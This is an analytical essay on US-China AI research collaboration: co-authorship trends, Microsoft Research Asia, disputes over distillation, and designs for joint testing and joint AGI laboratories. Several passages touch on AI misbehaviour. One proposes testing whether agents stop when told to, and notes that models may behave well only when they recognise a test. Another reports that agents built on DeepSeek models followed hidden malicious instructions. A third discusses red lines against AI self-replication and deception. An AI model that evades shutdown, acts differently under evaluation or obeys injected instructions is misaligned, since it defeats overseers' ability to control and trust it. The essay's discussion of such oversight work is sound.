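The most recent count covers NeurIPS, one of the leading AI conferences. WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI* found that 141 of the 5,290 papers at the 2025 conference had authors at both American and Chinese institutions, compared with 134 of 4,497 the year before. WIRED calls this fairly constant. The share of joint papers fell from 3.0% to 2.7%, a change small enough to be chance. The reporter used an AI coding tool to search the papers for institutions and checked as many results as possible by hand, so the counts are approximate.

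Across technology as a whole, collaboration is falling. *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, from the Australian think tank ASPI, covers more than 7 million papers on 74 critical technologies and finds that joint US-China research peaked in 2019. In 2016 nearly half of China's international collaborations involved American scientists, and the share has since fallen to just over a quarter. Public funding has fallen too. The UK's national research funder spent £112 million on joint projects with China in 2016 and £400,000 in 2022.

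ASPI also measures collaboration intensity, which is the number of joint papers divided by the average output of the two countries. Suppose two countries publish 1,000 and 3,000 papers and write 100 of them together. Their average output is 2,000, so the intensity is 5%. Years later they publish 2,000 and 10,000 papers and write 200 together. Their joint papers have doubled, but their average output has tripled to 6,000, so the intensity has fallen to 3.3%.

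ASPI's own formula uses the geometric average of the two countries' outputs (the square root of their product) to reduce the influence of one very productive country. This would give 5.8% and 4.5% in the same example. ASPI also gives a paper less weight if authors from other countries took part. On this measure, collaboration between the United States and China is gradually returning to its 2005 level. Chinese scientists publish far more than they used to, which alone would lower intensity, but ASPI's count of joint work has also fallen.

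Two network studies from 2026 look at AI alone. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) uses almost 2 million AI papers published between 1990 and 2021. It compares actual collaboration with random patterns in which each country kept roughly its own number of collaborations and partners, because raw counts favour big countries. In 2021 France wrote 198 papers with Italy and only 52 with Tunisia, but these made up about 5% of Italy's joint papers and almost 15% of Tunisia's. American and Chinese researchers wrote more papers together over time, but the total fell increasingly short of the number expected from the random patterns.

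The other study, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), covers 1.4 million publications up to 2025. It describes collaboration as peaking from 2017 to 2021, with a "strategic bifurcation" since then.

| Source | Coverage | Years | Result for the US and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| WIRED | One AI conference | 2024 and 2025 | 134 joint papers, then 141 |
| ASPI | 74 critical technologies | 2005 to 2024 | A peak in 2019, then a fall |
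| Gallo and colleagues | Almost 2 million AI papers | 1990 to 2021 | More joint papers, but further below expectation |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1.4 million AI papers | 2000 to 2025 | A peak from 2017 to 2021, then a split |

These results conflict less than they seem to, partly because they cover different subjects. ETO, a data project at Georgetown University, found that joint US-China papers on AI rose by about 3% in 2021, while Japanese government analysts found that joint papers across all fields fell by 5% that year. Joint research seems to have held up better in AI than in other sciences, at least at first. The remaining difference is mostly because the studies use different denominators. The number of joint AI papers can hold steady even as it shrinks as a share of everything the two countries publish and falls short of what their size would predict.

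Co-authorship also reflects decisions made years earlier. A NeurIPS spokesperson told WIRED that students and supervisors often keep working together long after the student has left. Fewer such ties may be forming now. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* reports that, among NeurIPS authors with a first degree from China, the share working in China rose from 57% in 2022 to 69% in 2025. If that continues, joint papers will probably decline even without new restrictions from either government.

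A university choosing a partner may find the national differences more useful than the overall trend. Gallo and colleagues found that the UK and Germany had moved towards the United States and away from China, while France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel had grown closer to both. Their collaboration data end in 2021, before Canada drew up its lists of sensitive fields and institutions.

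*China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*, a study of 5 million AI papers, provides some evidence that the joint work is good. But strong researchers find foreign partners more easily, so the partnership itself may explain only part of the greater impact.

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI, argued in Welch and Schneider's *AI's Regulatory Future* (2023) that ending joint research wouldn't slow China down much, because anyone with the skills, data and computing power can reproduce a result once it is online. This is still a good argument about university research. It has become weaker for frontier models, whose developers now keep many of their methods secret, but those methods don't appear in co-written papers either.

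### What happened at Microsoft Research Asia

Microsoft Research Asia involved much closer cooperation than co-written papers. The Beijing laboratory had five employees when Microsoft (1998) announced it. The company planned to spend $80 million on it over six years, expand it to 100 staff, and work closely with the Chinese government and local universities. Microsoft owned the laboratory outright, so it was never a joint venture, but it depended on Chinese talent. Its researchers published their work, and Microsoft used it in Windows, Xbox graphics and a better way to type Chinese characters.

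MacroPolo's *Who Benefits From American AI Research in China?* (2019), also by Sheehan, traces who gained from deep residual networks, the laboratory's most famous result. The four researchers behind it had all studied at universities in mainland China or Hong Kong, and none seems to have lived outside China before. They put their paper online right after winning an international image-recognition contest in 2015, so Microsoft's head start was short. Google's DeepMind soon used the technique in AlphaGo Zero, a system that taught itself to play Go better than any human. Bela's *AI paper by 4 Chinese paved way for ChatGPT, AlphaGo* reports that a *Nature* analysis found the residual networks paper to be the most cited of the century.

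All four authors then left Microsoft. Kaiming He joined Facebook in California. Two others went to Megvii, a Chinese computer vision company that the US government later put on the Entity List over surveillance in Xinjiang. The fourth helped found a self-driving car company in Beijing. Sheehan thinks Microsoft's largest gain may have been its reputation among the next generation of computer science graduates.

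Critics consider the whole laboratory a mistake. The Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank, argues that the laboratory trained a generation of Chinese experts and strengthened China's military and surveillance state. The Megvii case supports the point about surveillance. Sheehan accepts that China's AI industry would have developed significantly later if Microsoft had never come, but he doubts that closing the laboratory in 2012 would have had the same effect. Some researchers might have moved to America, and others might have gone to Baidu, which opened its own deep learning institute in 2013, or to a military laboratory that published nothing. By 2012 the researchers had already learned what they needed, so a government worried about this kind of transfer has to decide early.

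Microsoft kept the laboratory open but narrowed its work. According to the New York Times report *Microsoft Debates What to Do With A.I. Lab in China* (2024), the company restricted work there on quantum computing, facial recognition and synthetic media, and refused to hire from universities with military ties. It also kept researchers in China off the small teams that had early access to GPT-4, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time. Colleagues at a new outpost in Vancouver could use OpenAI's systems freely.

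Moving people proved harder. The Standard's *Microsoft retreats in China* reports that in 2024 Microsoft offered 1,000 of its top engineers in China a transfer to the United States or three other Western countries, and only about a third accepted. Many senior engineers instead joined Chinese universities and companies, where they could do advanced research and stay near their families. Partners who plan to protect a joint laboratory by relocating it should expect to lose a large part of the staff.

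### Building on each other's open models

Using an open-weight model requires no negotiated contract, because each comes with a standard licence. If the licence allows it, users can also publish retrained versions. In January 2025, for example, DeepSeek trained open models from Meta and Alibaba on answers from its R1 model and released the improved versions. A few weeks later, the American company Perplexity retrained R1 to answer questions that Chinese censorship had made it avoid, and released that version too.

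WIRED's figures show that Chinese and American researchers use each other's work. Meta's Llama models were a key element in 106 of the 2025 NeurIPS papers with Chinese authors, and Alibaba's Qwen models appeared in 63 papers with American ones. The transformer, the network design from Google behind nearly all language models, featured in 292 papers with Chinese authors. That count must understate how much Chinese researchers rely on it, and probably leaves out many papers that use a transformer without discussing it.

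Prominent American developers now also build commercial products on Chinese models, according to *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026). *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand* (The Deep View, 2026) reports that Qwen models passed 700 million downloads in January 2026. Downloads are a poor measure of users, however, because one company's machines may download the same file many times.

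Someone who downloads an open model benefits from the computing work that went into training it, without gaining access to the developer's chips. As a rough estimate, training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A small model with 7 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²³ operations, which would take one H100 chip about 50 years at 40% of its full speed. Retraining the finished model on 100 million tokens of medical text, for example, would take the same chip about three hours.

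Most releases also leave out the training data, much of the code and the record of what the developer tried and abandoned. Without these, a partner can adapt the model but can't rebuild it, and may struggle to find out why it behaves badly. The partner also has no say in the next version, which the developer may decide not to release. A joint project that depends on an open model should therefore keep its own copy and be able to switch to another model.

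Shared software comes closer to real joint development, because people on both sides write parts of the same code. PyTorch, the toolkit that most AI researchers use to build neural networks, began at Facebook. Huawei joined the foundation that supports PyTorch in 2023, although the company was on the US Entity List. It could join largely because US export rules mostly don't apply to code that anyone can read and download.

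### The dispute over copying closed models

Developers of closed models don't release their weights, but customers can still save the models' answers and train another model on them, a method called distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this to Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic considers distillation legitimate in itself, and says developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models, but it objects that the three companies broke its terms of service and got round its ban on users in China.

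China's commerce ministry called the American charges groundless. It described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and promised countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese firms over it. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports the statement in the context of a joint advisory from several US agencies.

Some independent evidence came in November from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings, job advertisements and government documents. The review found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output to train Chinese ones, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). The practice is therefore unlikely to be rare. The review doesn't settle whether the three companies used fake accounts, as Anthropic alleges. Anthropic is in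 the best position to know, but it also has a commercial interest in making the allegation.

Both sides are partly right, since training on another model's answers is an ordinary technique but the American companies have not consented to it. A joint project can avoid the argument by specifying in writing which models' answers the partners may use for training. The rule should also cover test results, because thousands of saved answers from a closed model would make good training material.

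### Joint reports and joint tests so far

Scientists from both sides already assess AI risks together. The International AI Safety Report grew out of the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, which China attended. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, about 100 experts contribute, and some 30 governments, including China's, have nominated members of its advisory panel. It summarises the evidence on AI's capabilities and risks but makes no policy recommendations, which helps people from rival countries to put their names to it. The US government took part in the first full edition, in January 2025, but declined to back the second, in February 2026.

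The International Dialogues on AI Safety are less official and more outspoken. They began in October 2023 and bring together senior scientists such as Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on "red lines" for AI. Among other things, no system should copy or improve itself without human approval, help build weapons of mass destruction, or deceive its own designers. These lines are useful as a statement of shared concern, but nobody can enforce a rule against deception until there is an agreed test for detecting it.

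Government institutes have tested AI models together, though without China. In November 2024, institutes from nine countries and the EU formed an international network. Its members from the United States, the UK and Singapore ran the first exercise, which tested Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. They found that small differences in method could noticeably change the scores. The next exercise covered ten languages, including Mandarin and Cantonese, and a third looked at AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. The exercises mostly used the kind of material that Bucknall and colleagues consider least risky.

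China's counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which appeared in February 2025. It links existing bodies such as Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory and mainly represents them abroad. It didn't take part in any of the three exercises. The member institutions have the engineers, so a foreign partner that wants to run a test will probably have to work with one of them, after the usual screening.

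American officials already test Chinese open models on their own. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that agents running on DeepSeek's models were far more likely than those running on American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. But no Chinese researcher helped choose the tasks, so Beijing could easily dismiss the result. The main benefit of joint testing is that it gives both sides a reason to believe the results.

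### A first joint test

A sensible first subject is whether an AI agent stops when someone tells it to. Both governments say they want people to stay in control of AI, and the test reveals very little about how to make a model more capable. The partners could run it in eight steps:

1. Define a pass. If the agent is halfway through sending ten emails, may it finish the one it is writing? The partners should settle such cases before they see any results.
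2. Write the tasks. Each side writes half of them in its own language, and the other side translates them and can reject any it finds unfair. The tasks take place in an invented office with invented files.
3. Choose one American and one Chinese open-weight model. Each side downloads both and compares digital fingerprints, short codes calculated from the files, to confirm that it has the same copies.
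4. Fix the settings in writing, including the instructions, the tools the agent may use, and the number of attempts.
5. Run everything twice, once on each side's own computers. Nobody needs access to the other's machines.
6. Exchange the records and mark a sample of them again, without seeing the other side's marks.
7. Publish the tasks, the settings, the scores and any disagreements.
8. Use the test privately. Each side can now run it on its own closed models at home and decide what to tell the other.

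The partners exchange no model weights and no answers from closed models. Letting them query each other's closed models through an API would show the developer all the questions and give the other partner answers it could train on.

The partners also need to know how much scores can differ by chance. With 200 tasks and a pass rate of about 80%, two teams doing exactly the same thing could differ by up to about eight percentage points. With 1,000 tasks, the figure is about 3.5 points. Markers can also agree by chance. If both sides pass 80% of the answers, they would agree on 68% of them even if they marked at random (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so 90% agreement is only 22 points better than chance.

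Once the tasks are public, developers can train models to pass them, and a model may behave well only because it recognises the test. Each side should therefore write some extra tasks and keep them secret. If a model does much worse on the secret tasks than on the public ones, its public score is unreliable.

### Whether small projects lead to larger ones

The record so far is discouraging for supporters of small projects, who often hope that these will build enough trust for larger ones. Tens of thousands of joint papers and more than two decades of Microsoft Research Asia didn't prevent the chip controls, and when relations got worse, Microsoft cut back the laboratory's work. Researchers who write papers together may well come to trust each other, but government officials decide whether to grant export licences.

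Small projects could even hinder larger ones. A government that wants to look cooperative can point to a joint report and do nothing more. A badly run test that ended in accusations of cheating would make the next proposal harder to defend.

Joint testing still has a better chance of leading to further cooperation than co-written papers do, because governments need its results. The US-China incident channel will work poorly unless the two sides agree on what makes a model dangerous. Tsinghua CISS, the centre that holds the unofficial talks with Brookings, sees opinion in the two countries starting to converge on AI safety. It notes that the head of DeepSeek and a co-founder of Z.ai, another Chinese developer, have recently discussed AGI and safety evaluation in public. This departs from the picture of China as interested only in applications, although two people in industry don't speak for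 the government.

It would be reasonable to go further only after the partners had reproduced each other's results on open models at least once, kept shared information confidential, and seen a government or company use the findings. If they then moved on to closed models, neither side could tell whether the other's reported score came from the model it actually uses or a safer one. They would need to build a tool together that proves which model someone tested without revealing the model.

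## Designing a joint laboratory

A joint laboratory would avoid the problem of proving which model a partner had tested, because both governments would have built the model together. But it would raise harder questions about who decides what the model will refuse to do, how many chips each side may run it on, and what happens when the governments disagree. The published designs cover only some of these questions, though they cover those in great detail.

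### A merger of two leading laboratories

Goldstein and Salib's plan is the simplest. A leading American laboratory and a leading Chinese one would merge their staff, knowledge and intellectual property into an institution they call OpenSeek, after OpenAI and DeepSeek. It would attract researchers by offering the highest pay, the best colleagues and the most computing power. Goldstein and Salib add that ideas already leak between rival companies at Silicon Valley house parties. Companies try to prevent this, but a joint laboratory would encourage it, because its purpose is to help both countries advance together.

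OpenSeek would train one base model and then fine-tune it twice, once for each country. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller set of examples, which changes how a model behaves without training it again from scratch. The two countries would also split inference compute roughly equally.

Goldstein and Salib don't propose a site, a voting rule or a way to settle disputes. With two equal owners, the obvious rule is that both must agree, but this lets either one block any decision. The partners could make deadlock less likely by giving one director authority over daily work. The governments would then decide only a few things, such as whether to start a much larger training run or put a new model into use.

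### Splitting the chips

Suppose the American side has 10 million chips and the Chinese side has 1 million of the same kind. An equal split of all 11 million would leave each side with 5.5 million, so the American side would have to give the Chinese side access to 4.5 million of its chips. If the Chinese chips were half as fast, they would count as 500,000, and the figure would rise to 4.75 million.

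Goldstein and Salib would divide only inference compute, but a chip can train a model one day and run one the next. If both sides said they used 40% of their chips for inference, they would be dividing 4.4 million chips, and only 1.8 million would change hands. A government that wanted to give up less could describe more of its chips as training chips. The partners would therefore have to count all chips or find a way to check how each chip was being used.

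They could also share only chips that they bought together. The table compares these arrangements.

| Arrangement | American side can use | Chinese side can use | Existing chips whose use changes hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 10 million | 1 million | None |
| Equal split of all chips | 5.5 million | 5.5 million | 4.5 million |
| Equal split of the 40% used for inference | 8.2 million | 2.8 million | 1.8 million |
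| Equal split of 1 million new chips, nothing else | 10.5 million | 1.5 million | None |

The last arrangement seems the most likely to be accepted by a government, but the American side could still run seven times as many copies of the same model. That would do little to preserve the balance of power, which is the main reason for sharing the model. Any equal split would also have to be updated regularly. If the American side added 5 million chips the following year and the Chinese side added 500,000, the American side would have to transfer access to another 2.25 million chips to the Chinese side.

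Current American policy is far from allowing this. Access to 4.5 million H100s would be almost 6,000 times the amount above which the November 2026 rule requires a licence. Washington has still allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) treats this as a sign that the US government isn't always behaving as if it were in a race. But the government can stop licensing sales at any time, while an equal split would be a standing obligation.

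Parts of Congress want to go further in the other direction. Fudan University's commentary on the May summit notes that the House Foreign Affairs Committee has advanced the MATCH Act, which would align American and allied controls on chipmaking equipment. Supporters of a compute lead also have reasons unrelated to safety. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, argues that whichever country leads in deploying compute worldwide will have leverage over the rules for using it, and that American leadership can crowd out Chinese influence. Officials who agree will see an equal split as giving up their best source of leverage.

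The location of the chips matters nearly as much as their number. The United States could cut off China's remote access to chips on American soil in a crisis, and China would know this, but it couldn't recover chips it had shipped to China. The partners might start with a small amount of remote access and increase it after each year in which both kept their promises, though China would depend on American goodwill throughout.

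### An Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill's plan gives far more detail, although he expects many of the specifics to be wrong. The United States and eight other democracies would found the project. It would hire one or more companies to develop the AI and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Half of its computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. Under the draft treaty Forethought published with the plan, members would need the project's approval and oversight to train a model using more than 10²⁷ operations.

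Several features are meant to restrain the United States. The leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut down the data centres, in case Washington tried to seize the data centres after the project had built AGI. But if any one founder could use the switches alone, nine governments could each stop the whole project. In the notes to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a newsletter version of the plan, MacAskill suggests an alternative that Washington might find easier to accept. Each founder would own a fixed share of the chips and could destroy only its own.

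MacAskill also wants to encrypt the weights so that nobody can read them unless two thirds of the founders agree. One way to do this is secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir invented. In the simplest version, the secret is the number at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each partner receives one point on the line. Any two partners can draw the line and find the secret. One partner alone learns nothing, because a line through a single point could cross the axis anywhere. To require six partners out of nine, the designers would replace the line with a curve that takes six points to determine.

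Secret sharing protects a stored file, but a computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model. Whoever controls that computer could then copy them unless the chip prevented it. The shut-off switches are also vulnerable to whoever controls the site, because a government with soldiers around a data centre has time to look for the switch and disconnect it. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), international proposals of this kind depend on hardware-based enforcement that isn't yet reliable enough for governments.

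MacAskill has grown more doubtful about the idea since he wrote the plan. He now thinks it more likely that AI research done by AI will speed up progress only modestly, and that ordinary commercial incentives will be enough to make AI systems do what people want. Both would weaken the case for a monopoly.

### How the real Intelsat worked

Intelsat built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States had a large technical lead and enough money to build it alone, as Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts. It brought in partners because it wanted a quick success in the space race and influence in developing countries. It also feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a network that served only rich countries.

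The US Congress created a company, COMSAT, in August 1962 to work with other countries on a satellite system. Two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European states signed interim agreements, and COMSAT managed the system. Each country's share of the votes depended on how much it was expected to use the satellites. The United States started with 60.1%, and the rules ensured that its share would never fall below 50.5%.

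The United States still needed other members' support for fourteen kinds of important decision, which required the American votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so Washington also needed some European votes. If the members hadn't agreed after 60 days, some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, needed only 8.5% on top of the American votes. The Europeans alone could therefore delay a launch but couldn't stop it for good. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

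Washington got early control of Intelsat in return for a promise to renegotiate. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every continent in 1969. The permanent agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40% no matter how much the country used the system, moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat by 1979, and gave members a procedure for setting up regional networks. Competition from other satellites and fibre-optic cables later eroded Intelsat's position, and its members privatised it in 2001.

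Intelsat is good evidence that a dominant country will sometimes accept limits on its power in return for speed and legitimacy, but weaker evidence about cooperation between rivals. The Americans avoided negotiating through the United Nations, partly because they feared that the Soviet Union would cause delays, and the Soviets later set up a small network of their own. China joined Intelsat in 1977, when the system was already running and the Americans no longer had a majority.

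China lost little by joining late, because a satellite network was just as useful in 1977 as in 1965. A latecomer to an AGI project might find that others had already built the decisive technology and settled how to use it. MacAskill's draft treaty provides for permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. If AGI led quickly to something much more powerful, five years would be far too long for China to wait. Forethought also concedes that the United States might be less willing to promise to take a smaller share later if it expected its lead to grow.

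### Counting the votes

In MacAskill's scheme, the United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. Countries "in good standing", meaning those that stopped training their own frontier models, would share 10%. The remaining 23% would be for sale to other members. The United States could settle most questions alone, because they would require only a simple majority.

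Major decisions include choosing which company builds the AI, setting limits on its values, deploying a model and releasing its weights. The plan's main text requires major decisions to have two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine), but the draft treaty requires only two thirds of the votes. The next table assumes that all the equity carries votes and that China buys the whole 23%.

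| Who votes in favour | Share of the votes | Two thirds of the votes? | Six of nine founders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 52% | No | No |
| All nine founders | 67% | Yes, barely | Yes |
| United States and China | 75% | Yes | No |
| Everyone except China | 77% | Yes | Yes |
| Everyone except the United States | 48% | No | Yes |

The founders' 67% of the vote is just above the 66.7% they need to pass a major decision, so China couldn't block one even if it bought everything on offer. If all the countries in good standing voted with China, together they would have only 33%, just short of the third needed to block. China would have to win over nearly all of them and at least one founder. MacAskill thinks the largest training run could cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. At that price, a 23% stake would cost China $230 billion without giving it a veto.

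The founder rule matters most to America's allies. Without it, the United States and China could pass any major decision together over everyone else's objections. The allies also need it because companies may buy some of the 23%, and company shares carry no votes. If companies bought all of it, only 77% of the equity would carry votes, and the American 52% would amount to 67.5% of them. Under the draft treaty, the United States could then make every major decision alone. The same could happen at the start, before anyone had bought the 23%, unless unsold shares counted towards the total.

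### What China would gain by joining

Even without joining, a country in good standing would get cheap access to some models, trade in AI products and a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate its sovereignty. If China joined, it would also get a share of the profits, some votes and the right to buy frontier chips. The chips would probably be worth the most to it. If Beijing puts applications ahead of AGI, as Kyle Chan (2026) also told a congressional committee in April, it could do a great deal with more chips and ordinary models.

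The limit of 10²⁷ operations on China's own training would not constrain it much at first, since that is about 250 times what DeepSeek used for R1. But the project could change the limit later, and the draft treaty doesn't list such a change as a major decision. The United States, the country China trusts least, might therefore be able to lower the limit with its 52% of the vote alone, and China would have to trust it not to.

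A permanent American majority would also be hard to reconcile with Beijing's public position, whatever the price of chips. Just Security's *The AI Action Plans* describes China's 2025 plan for governing AI as opposed to American hegemony and in favour of multilateralism.

A higher threshold would give China more say. If it owned the whole 23%, it could block a major decision alone only if the threshold were above 77%. At 80%, for example, it would have a veto as long as it kept more than 20% of the equity. But the smaller founders and the countries in good standing could then also block decisions together, which would make deadlock more likely. Making China a tenth founder would achieve little by itself, because a decision would need only seven founders and the other nine could supply them.

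Intelsat's extra 12.5% suggests a better rule, since Washington couldn't reach that number without the Europeans. For a few decisions, an AGI project could require the American votes plus at least half of the votes that non-founders hold. China would have 23 of those 33 percentage points, so none of these decisions could pass without its consent. The rule could cover lowering the limit on outside training, changing the model's values and deploying a new model. It wouldn't cover budgets and staffing, so China couldn't paralyse the project over small matters.

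The United States and China could require both governments' consent to start a risky training run, but let either one pause a run for, say, 30 days. Each would lose some time to unjustified pauses, but neither could rush the other into something it thought dangerous. American officials would still object to any Chinese veto, and MacAskill prefers a project governed by democracies.

### A CERN for AI

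CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is the model people mention most often. According to CERN, it began in 1954 and has 24 member states and a budget of 1.3 billion Swiss francs. Each member state has one vote on its council. Chatham House points out that CERN is better protected from political pressure than a national laboratory because its founding convention makes it an intergovernmental organisation, with legal immunities and money directly from governments. CERN still ended its cooperation with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, so the protection has limits.

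In an informal history that he calls a patchwork of inferences, Konrad Seifert argues that Washington supported CERN partly to tie West Germany to its neighbours and to keep French scientists working on something other than bombs. A laboratory without test reactors suited both aims. If he is right, CERN is an example of choosing a joint laboratory's subject to draw talent away from weapons.

CERN is a poor model for how a joint AI laboratory should handle its results. CERN's convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its findings. Those terms are easy to accept when the finding is a new particle, but a frontier model has military uses, and publishing it would mean giving everyone the weights. If the joint laboratory kept the weights secret, it would need guards, security checks and rules about who could use them, and it would lose much of what makes CERN attractive.

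People also use the label "CERN for AI" for very different projects. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* cites a Simon Institute survey that found 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects using the name, ranging from a testing institute to a builder of frontier models. The versions with the most political support are European. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* proposes starting with the EU, its close neighbours, the UK, Switzerland and Canada, and says others might join later in outer tiers of membership. CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026) presents the idea as a way to restore Europe's technological sovereignty. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) offers a similar plan for middle powers that want to depend less on the US and China.

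Two proposals come closer to admitting China. The Future of Life Institute (2024), an American non-profit, proposed moving all frontier training into one international facility, which would share its models under the supervision of a separate monitoring agency. Only countries that signed verifiable commitments could import large numbers of chips. China could presumably join by signing, though it would depend on chip exporters to treat it fairly. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *China has all but caught up*, wants a deal with China and an international effort on medicine and science that makes AI a public good. He sees a speech by Xi in the summer of 2026 as an opening, but isn't sure whether to take it at face value.

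Neither proposal sets out votes, money or staffing, so nobody seems to have worked out how a CERN-like laboratory that includes China would run. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage said in 2024 that the idea's main obstacle was the lack of a detailed plan that fitted the interests of companies and countries. That obstacle remains for any version that includes China. Copying CERN's rule of one vote per country wouldn't remove it, because neither the United States nor China would accept the same vote as Portugal on a question of national security.

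### How the designs compare

| | US-China merger | Intelsat for AGI | CERN-like laboratory with China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the model's values | Each country, for its own version | Two thirds of the votes, and perhaps of the founders | Not settled |
| How it stays ahead of private companies | Pay, talent and government money | Larger training runs and a limit on outside training | One facility for all frontier training, in the Future of Life Institute's version |
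| Speed of decision | Slow if both governments must agree | Fast on most matters, because the United States can decide alone | Slow if every member has an equal vote |
| Site | Not settled | Half in the United States, half in other founding countries | Probably one neutral country |
| Countries left out | No role | Cheap access and 10% of the equity if they stop frontier training | Could join by accepting the rules |

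#### The model's values

Two national versions would let the partners avoid arguing about Taiwan or free speech, but before training the shared base model they would still need to agree on whether to include text that China censors. They would also want common safety rules, such as refusing to help with biological weapons, but either country could later train its own copy to ignore them. Perplexity's retraining of DeepSeek's R1 shows that even a small company can change how a finished model behaves. The partners could agree not to use either version until it has passed tests that both sides wrote.

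MacAskill's project would have a single set of limits on the AI's values, including that it must not be loyal to any one country or person. This would protect members against a coup carried out with the AI's help. However, China would have to use a model whose principles other governments had chosen.

#### Staying ahead of private companies

Goldstein and Salib's argument holds only if OpenSeek is the best laboratory in the world. If an American company overtook it, Washington could use that company's model and Beijing would again be at a disadvantage. High salaries and government funding might not prevent this, because rivals can also pay well and don't need two governments' permission to start a training run. The agreement would need a further rule, perhaps that any company with a better model must license it to the laboratory on equal terms for both countries.

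The scale required is also growing. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* estimated that a European laboratory would need about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips, at a handful of sites, to compete with the leading companies by 2026. The centre's *CERN for AI* puts the cost at €30–35 billion over three years, or roughly eight times CERN's budget each year. Even so, the critic who calls the idea a distraction expects a new laboratory to stay two or three generations of models behind unless private companies pause.

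Merging existing laboratories would avoid a slow start, but that critic thinks it would be much harder than founding a new one, because the heads of the companies wouldn't give up control. However, New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) quotes Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, as saying it was always his dream that developers would collaborate scientifically as AGI approached. He was answering a question about what he would do if every other big company agreed to pause, a condition that would be very hard to meet.

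A legal monopoly would rule out open competitors, but it wouldn't reveal secret ones. Rendall and colleagues compare these plans to the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed that an international authority control atomic energy. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the new system was working. China could make the same complaint about a plan under which it would stop frontier training while an American-led project continued.

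#### Speed and emergencies

Setting up the institution may take longer than designing its first model. Intelsat took only two years to get from an American law to a signed agreement, because a few allies negotiated temporary terms. CERN took almost four and a half years from the first public proposal to full ratification. At CERN's pace, a laboratory proposed today would gain legal force in 2031.

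Once the laboratory was running, its staff would need a way to stop work quickly. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) is about a project under the US government alone, but several of its suggestions would suit a joint one. Technical teams would report at fixed intervals, after each set increase in compute, and whenever a model showed an ability listed as dangerous. Either the teams or the leadership could trigger an emergency pause. Someone who disagreed with a safety decision could stay anonymous by sending a representative to argue the case.

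A joint laboratory would also have to ensure that warnings reach both governments at the same moment. Otherwise, the government that heard first could copy the model or cut off access before the other knew. The United States already had a system in the 1970s that automatically sent urgent intelligence to all its intended recipients at once. It would be harder to persuade staff to report bad news to a foreign government as promptly as to their own.

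#### Site

If the laboratory were in the United States, Chinese staff would need visas, and export rules would restrict what colleagues could show them. If it were in China, the American government would lose control of the chips. A neutral country such as Switzerland would only partly solve the problems of an American site, since American export rules apply to the chips wherever they are. Legal immunity would keep the local police out, but the American government could still refuse a licence for the next shipment of chips.

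Many researchers might also refuse to move, as Microsoft found when it offered to relocate its engineers from China. Two matching campuses, one in each country, would keep more of them. Each would have its own chips and copy of the code, so either could continue if the other closed. But each government could take over the campus in its country, with everything in it.

#### Countries left out

OpenSeek gives other countries nothing except, perhaps, a lower risk of war. MacAskill would give them 10% of the equity but little influence. He would divide half of that 10% equally between countries, so if 180 qualified, each would get less than 0.03% of the equity from that half. The other half depends on population. Only countries with more than 1% of the investment would sit on the board, so almost none would have a seat.

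Taiwan's factories make the chips that the project would depend on, but MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join. Taiwan could invest under the name Chinese Taipei, perhaps on better terms in return for access to its factories, though it would have good reason to demand more.

### The conditions each design needs

The US-China merger needs the most political change. Both governments would have to believe that racing is more dangerous than sharing at a time when neither was far ahead. Washington would have to license access to chips at thousands of times its present limit, and both governments would need a claim on any better model built by a private company. If they shared the model without the chips, the laboratory might still slow the race, but it wouldn't give China equality.

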